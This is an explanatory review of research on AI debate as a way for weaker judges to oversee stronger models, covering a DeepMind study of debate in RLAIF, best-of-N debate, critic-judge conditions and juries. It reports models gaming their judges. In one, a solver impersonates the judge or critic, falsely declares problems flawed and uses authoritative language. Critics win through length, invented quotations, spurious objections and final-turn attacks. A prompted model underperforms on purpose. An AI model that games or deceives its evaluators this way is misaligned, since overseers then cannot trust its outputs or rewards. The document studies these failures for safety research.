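Experiments in 2024 mostly measured whether debate helped the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but two consultants who never saw each other's arguments helped the judge almost as much as a debate did. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined twelve mistakes its strongest judge made on logic questions. Eleven were the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

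Debaters in these studies mostly defended answers the researchers had assigned, so the results don't show whether training on debate makes a model's own answers more accurate. That accuracy matters most if people will use the model without a debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge, which they never updated. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Except in one comparison, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

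Training on a problem went like this:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes out of eight go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
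5. The shared model learns from both roles, with about half of each batch going to each.

Bob is an adversary with no answer of his own. He gains by defeating Alice even when she is right, so the rules force him to argue against the truth whenever she finds it. Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid this.

The researchers compared debate with two other training methods. One trained the model on the judge's verdict, without a critic. The other trained it on the right answers, to show roughly how well the model could do.

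| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Accuracy as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% | fell |
| judge who has read Bob's critique | 74.7% | stayed near its peak |
| right answers | 77.3% | levelled off |

At its peak, debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. The gain of 2.1 points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The evidence is also weaker because they pooled runs with different word limits and prompts, three without a critic and four with one, and had only one run with the right answers.

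The last column matters more in practice because a developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

### How the judge's verdicts held up

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts match the facts. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, it equals

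(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.63. A judge who accepts all the right answers and 28 of the 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.22, even though 72% of the verdicts are correct. The coefficient therefore drops when a judge starts to accept almost everything.

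Without a critic, the coefficient declined steadily. Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice didn't develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

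Models can easily reuse tricks of this kind on new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on right answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any question, while mathematical skills apply to fewer. If so, a few training problems that reward a trick could teach the model to use it everywhere.

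Other ways of protecting the judge did worse than no protection. Hacking came sooner when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. Alice's accuracy peaked lower and fell faster when she had to write in short numbered steps.

A separate set of runs used a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Adding a third turn, in which Alice answered the critique, made this judge more reliable and Alice more accurate. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. The weaker judge's debates contained poor arguments, though. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and she replied in capital letters.

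The researchers also prompted Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Training then brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, since training can override a prompt much more easily than a habit the model learned in earlier training.

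### A critic who wins by length

In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob won almost every debate. His critiques kept getting longer, and the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced by a penalty that grew with the excess, prevented it.

The word limits also restrict honest critics, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The theoretical protocols limit how much the judge must check, whereas the word limit mainly keeps a player from exploiting one of the judge's biases. A stronger critic might find another bias to exploit within 150 words. At that length, Bob already used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

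One prompt told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved the same way as a Bob whose prompt asked for the strongest case against Alice. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped. Others objected to the wording of the problem, for example that it didn't specify whether the numbers were real or complex. These objections sometimes won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

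Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which a model also learned to solve and criticise mathematics problems before a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections that made the judge worse at judging. The critic harshly condemned solutions whether they were right or wrong. In longer debates it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. This is the last-mover advantage that Kovařík and Carey proposed as a warning sign. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems in that experiment were easy for the model from the start, and think this led Wells and colleagues to limit how long the model could reason.

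Alice can improve while the judge gets worse because her incentive depends only on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. These made-up numbers illustrate this for a case where 70% of her answers are right.

| What Bob does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's gain from being right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| criticises fairly | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 87% |
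| attacks everything, with some success | 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 57% |
| always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 | 30% |

In the second row the judge rejects most correct answers, but being correct still raises Alice's expected reward by 0.35. In the third row she has no reason to solve the problem. The critic in the experiment by Wells and colleagues was moving the judge towards the third row, and Bob brought the judge close to it when he had no word limit.

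### Why a steady win rate doesn't prove convergence

Alice's win rate can stay constant when both players have stopped changing, when they keep changing at the same pace, or when they cycle through the same strategies.

Suppose two models play matching pennies on many kinds of question and take turns switching to the best reply, so that on each kind they cycle through the four cells of the payoff table. If a quarter of the kinds are in each cell at any moment, the Matcher always wins 50% overall, even though the players never settle on a strategy for any kind. A cross-play test, which pairs versions of the players from different points in training, reveals this cycling.

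| How many steps later the Matcher's version is | Matcher's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 50% |

A Matcher from one step later has adapted to the Mismatcher's present choice and always wins. A Matcher from three steps later always loses, so its extra training has produced no lasting improvement. Later versions would keep beating old opponents if the players were improving, and the win rate would be the same in every row if they had converged.

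Kenton and colleagues ran this test on the version of debate with a 100-word limit. They paired each player with opponents from the same point in training and from points 5% earlier and later. Later versions of Alice did better against a fixed Bob over roughly the first 40% of training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice over roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. Alice's accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time.

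This is better evidence than a steady win rate, but the test can still miss problems. In the table, versions half a circuit apart win half the time, just like versions from the same moment, so a test that only compares versions 5% apart could miss a cycle that took 10% of training. The opponents also all come from the same training run, so cross-play wouldn't reveal a strong line of attack that neither player ever tried. Buhl and colleagues worried about this exploration problem.

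Debate training can also converge to a useless result, as it did for Guan and Hou, even though they had carefully matched their rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Whether the critic needs to learn

If the benefit comes from having any critic at all, developers could use a fixed one and avoid the risk of training a critic that learns to deceive the judge. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* without training any model. Instead, they generated many arguments and picked the ones that did best with the judge, which takes less compute than training.

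For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. With replies, this came to more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model read the arguments and gave the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers imitated a stronger critic by giving more weight to the critiques that lowered this probability most, and a stronger proposer by giving more weight to the solutions that survived the critiques best.

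On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming, visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) or formal proofs in Lean. Adding the reply helped on programming and the visual puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs.

In one programming example, the judge's assessment of a wrong solution depended on which critique it read. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The proposed solution used the incorrect formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. A weak critique also gave 6 for that case and dismissed the match as accidental, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger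 critique gave 4 and presented this as a refutation of the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The case does refute the formula, but the true value is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and the walk then takes 4 more steps on average to reach the other. The judge rejected a wrong solution because of a critique whose arithmetic was also wrong. A critic that learned from such verdicts would get the same reward for a confident wrong number as for the right one.

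Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn gave results similar to having no critic, or worse, so they concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible. Training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every question, which a fixed critic might never expose, but selecting among 50 solutions to one question can't. Arcadia Alignment studied 28 questions in its main analysis and calls its result on critics inconclusive, because selecting a few extreme critiques makes the estimates noisy.

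Even a critic that assesses solutions well may struggle to persuade the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues held Alice fixed and trained Bob using the right answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too hard to persuade.

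### When a critic gives the judge something to use

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests two conditions that a critic and judge must meet. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose an answer and a critic of the same strength say whether it agreed. Unlike Kenton's Bob, this critic could endorse a correct answer. A weaker judge then ruled on the answer. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points, when the critic was added to a proposer that otherwise defended its answer alone. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

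| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3.) In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge checked far less once the critic had spoken, summarising its disagreement as testimony.

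Where the critic helped, the main effect was that the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Endorsing a wrong answer is more harmful in training than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards bad reasoning. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the models that benefited were also the more capable ones. In the post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. Explaining the benefit by a gap between critic and judge instead has different implications for stronger AI systems, because the gap might widen as debaters improve, but a human judge's capability won't rise with theirs.

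The two conditions also help interpret the DeepMind results. The model started at about the judge's level in mathematics, so Bob may have had little to tell the judge until training improved him. He progressed slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth, which suggests that the second condition, a judge who checks the critic's claims, was harder to meet.

### Debates that tell the judge nothing

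A debate can also be stable and convey no information. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) treats competitive debate as "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff.

Suppose the question is whether a computer-written maths problem contains a mistake. Alice must say yes and Bob must say no. As in the model of pros and cons, the judge adds the strength of each statement to the log-odds. If Alice calls the problem "fundamentally flawed" 95% of the time when it has a mistake and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the strength is ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46, which raises the judge's probability of a mistake from 50% to 61%. If she says it 95% of the time in both cases, the strength is ln 1 = 0 and the judge learns nothing.

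Once both debaters talk this way, a judge who understands their strategies should ignore them, and then neither debater can gain by saying something else. In this "babbling" equilibrium, the judge makes exactly as many errors as without a debate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, competition guarantees no fewer errors than this. They accept that debates can also have informative equilibria, and that the 2024 experiments may have reached some.

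Their theorem assumes that the judge draws every conclusion the available evidence allows, so the debaters can help only by adding information. This leaves out the main purpose of a debate before a bounded judge, which is to help the judge reason about information it already has. In the addition game, the judge has the whole list, and a judge with unlimited reasoning would already know the total. The debaters help a bounded judge by reducing the work to one addition, which the judge can check in order to penalise a false statement. Babbling is therefore a serious risk mainly when the judge can't check the claims and has no rule that penalises false ones.

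Chen and colleagues also ran debates between language models about mistakes in other models' answers. For four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that emphasises finding every mistake. Debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. These results are worse than a babbling equilibrium, in which listening to the debaters does not harm the judge's decision.

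They recommend a collaborative debate in which each side supplies missing evidence and concedes good points, and it did better in their tests. Their theory rewards each debater for the information its message gives about the true answer. Nobody can calculate that reward without knowing the answer, so a developer couldn't use it for training on the questions where debate is most needed. In the experiments, they prompted the models to cooperate, but Bob's "honest" prompt in the DeepMind experiment shows how easily training can override a prompt.

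### Systematic errors and juries

Nearly all of these failures start with a predictable error by the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Voudouris et al., 2026) shows that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and adding more such judges doesn't help. Training makes the second case more likely, because a debater learns the arguments that fool the whole panel. If the judges have different weaknesses, the debater has to find an argument that exploits at least two of them at once.

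Carro and colleagues tested juries and single judges, both human and AI, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the early history of supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The five experiments included 507 people.

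| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| people, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| people, after hearing one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped human judges, and weighted voting gave them their best result. For language models, the effect varied by judge, and no voting or discussion method significantly improved their panels, even with more members. In panels of similar models, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in diverse panels, which fits the argument for diversity.

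The comparison favours people less than the paper's title suggests. Chance accuracy is 50%, so people started below chance and ended only modestly above it. The two models in the table started near 85% and had much less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also report that people's learning carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is no evidence of an effect because their test gives a p-value of 1.0.

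The debaters in this study were also not trained against these judges. The single judge in the DeepMind experiment looked reliable at the start too, and became unreliable only as Alice learned what it would accept. This study did not test whether a diverse jury, human or artificial, would stay reliable against debaters trained to persuade it.
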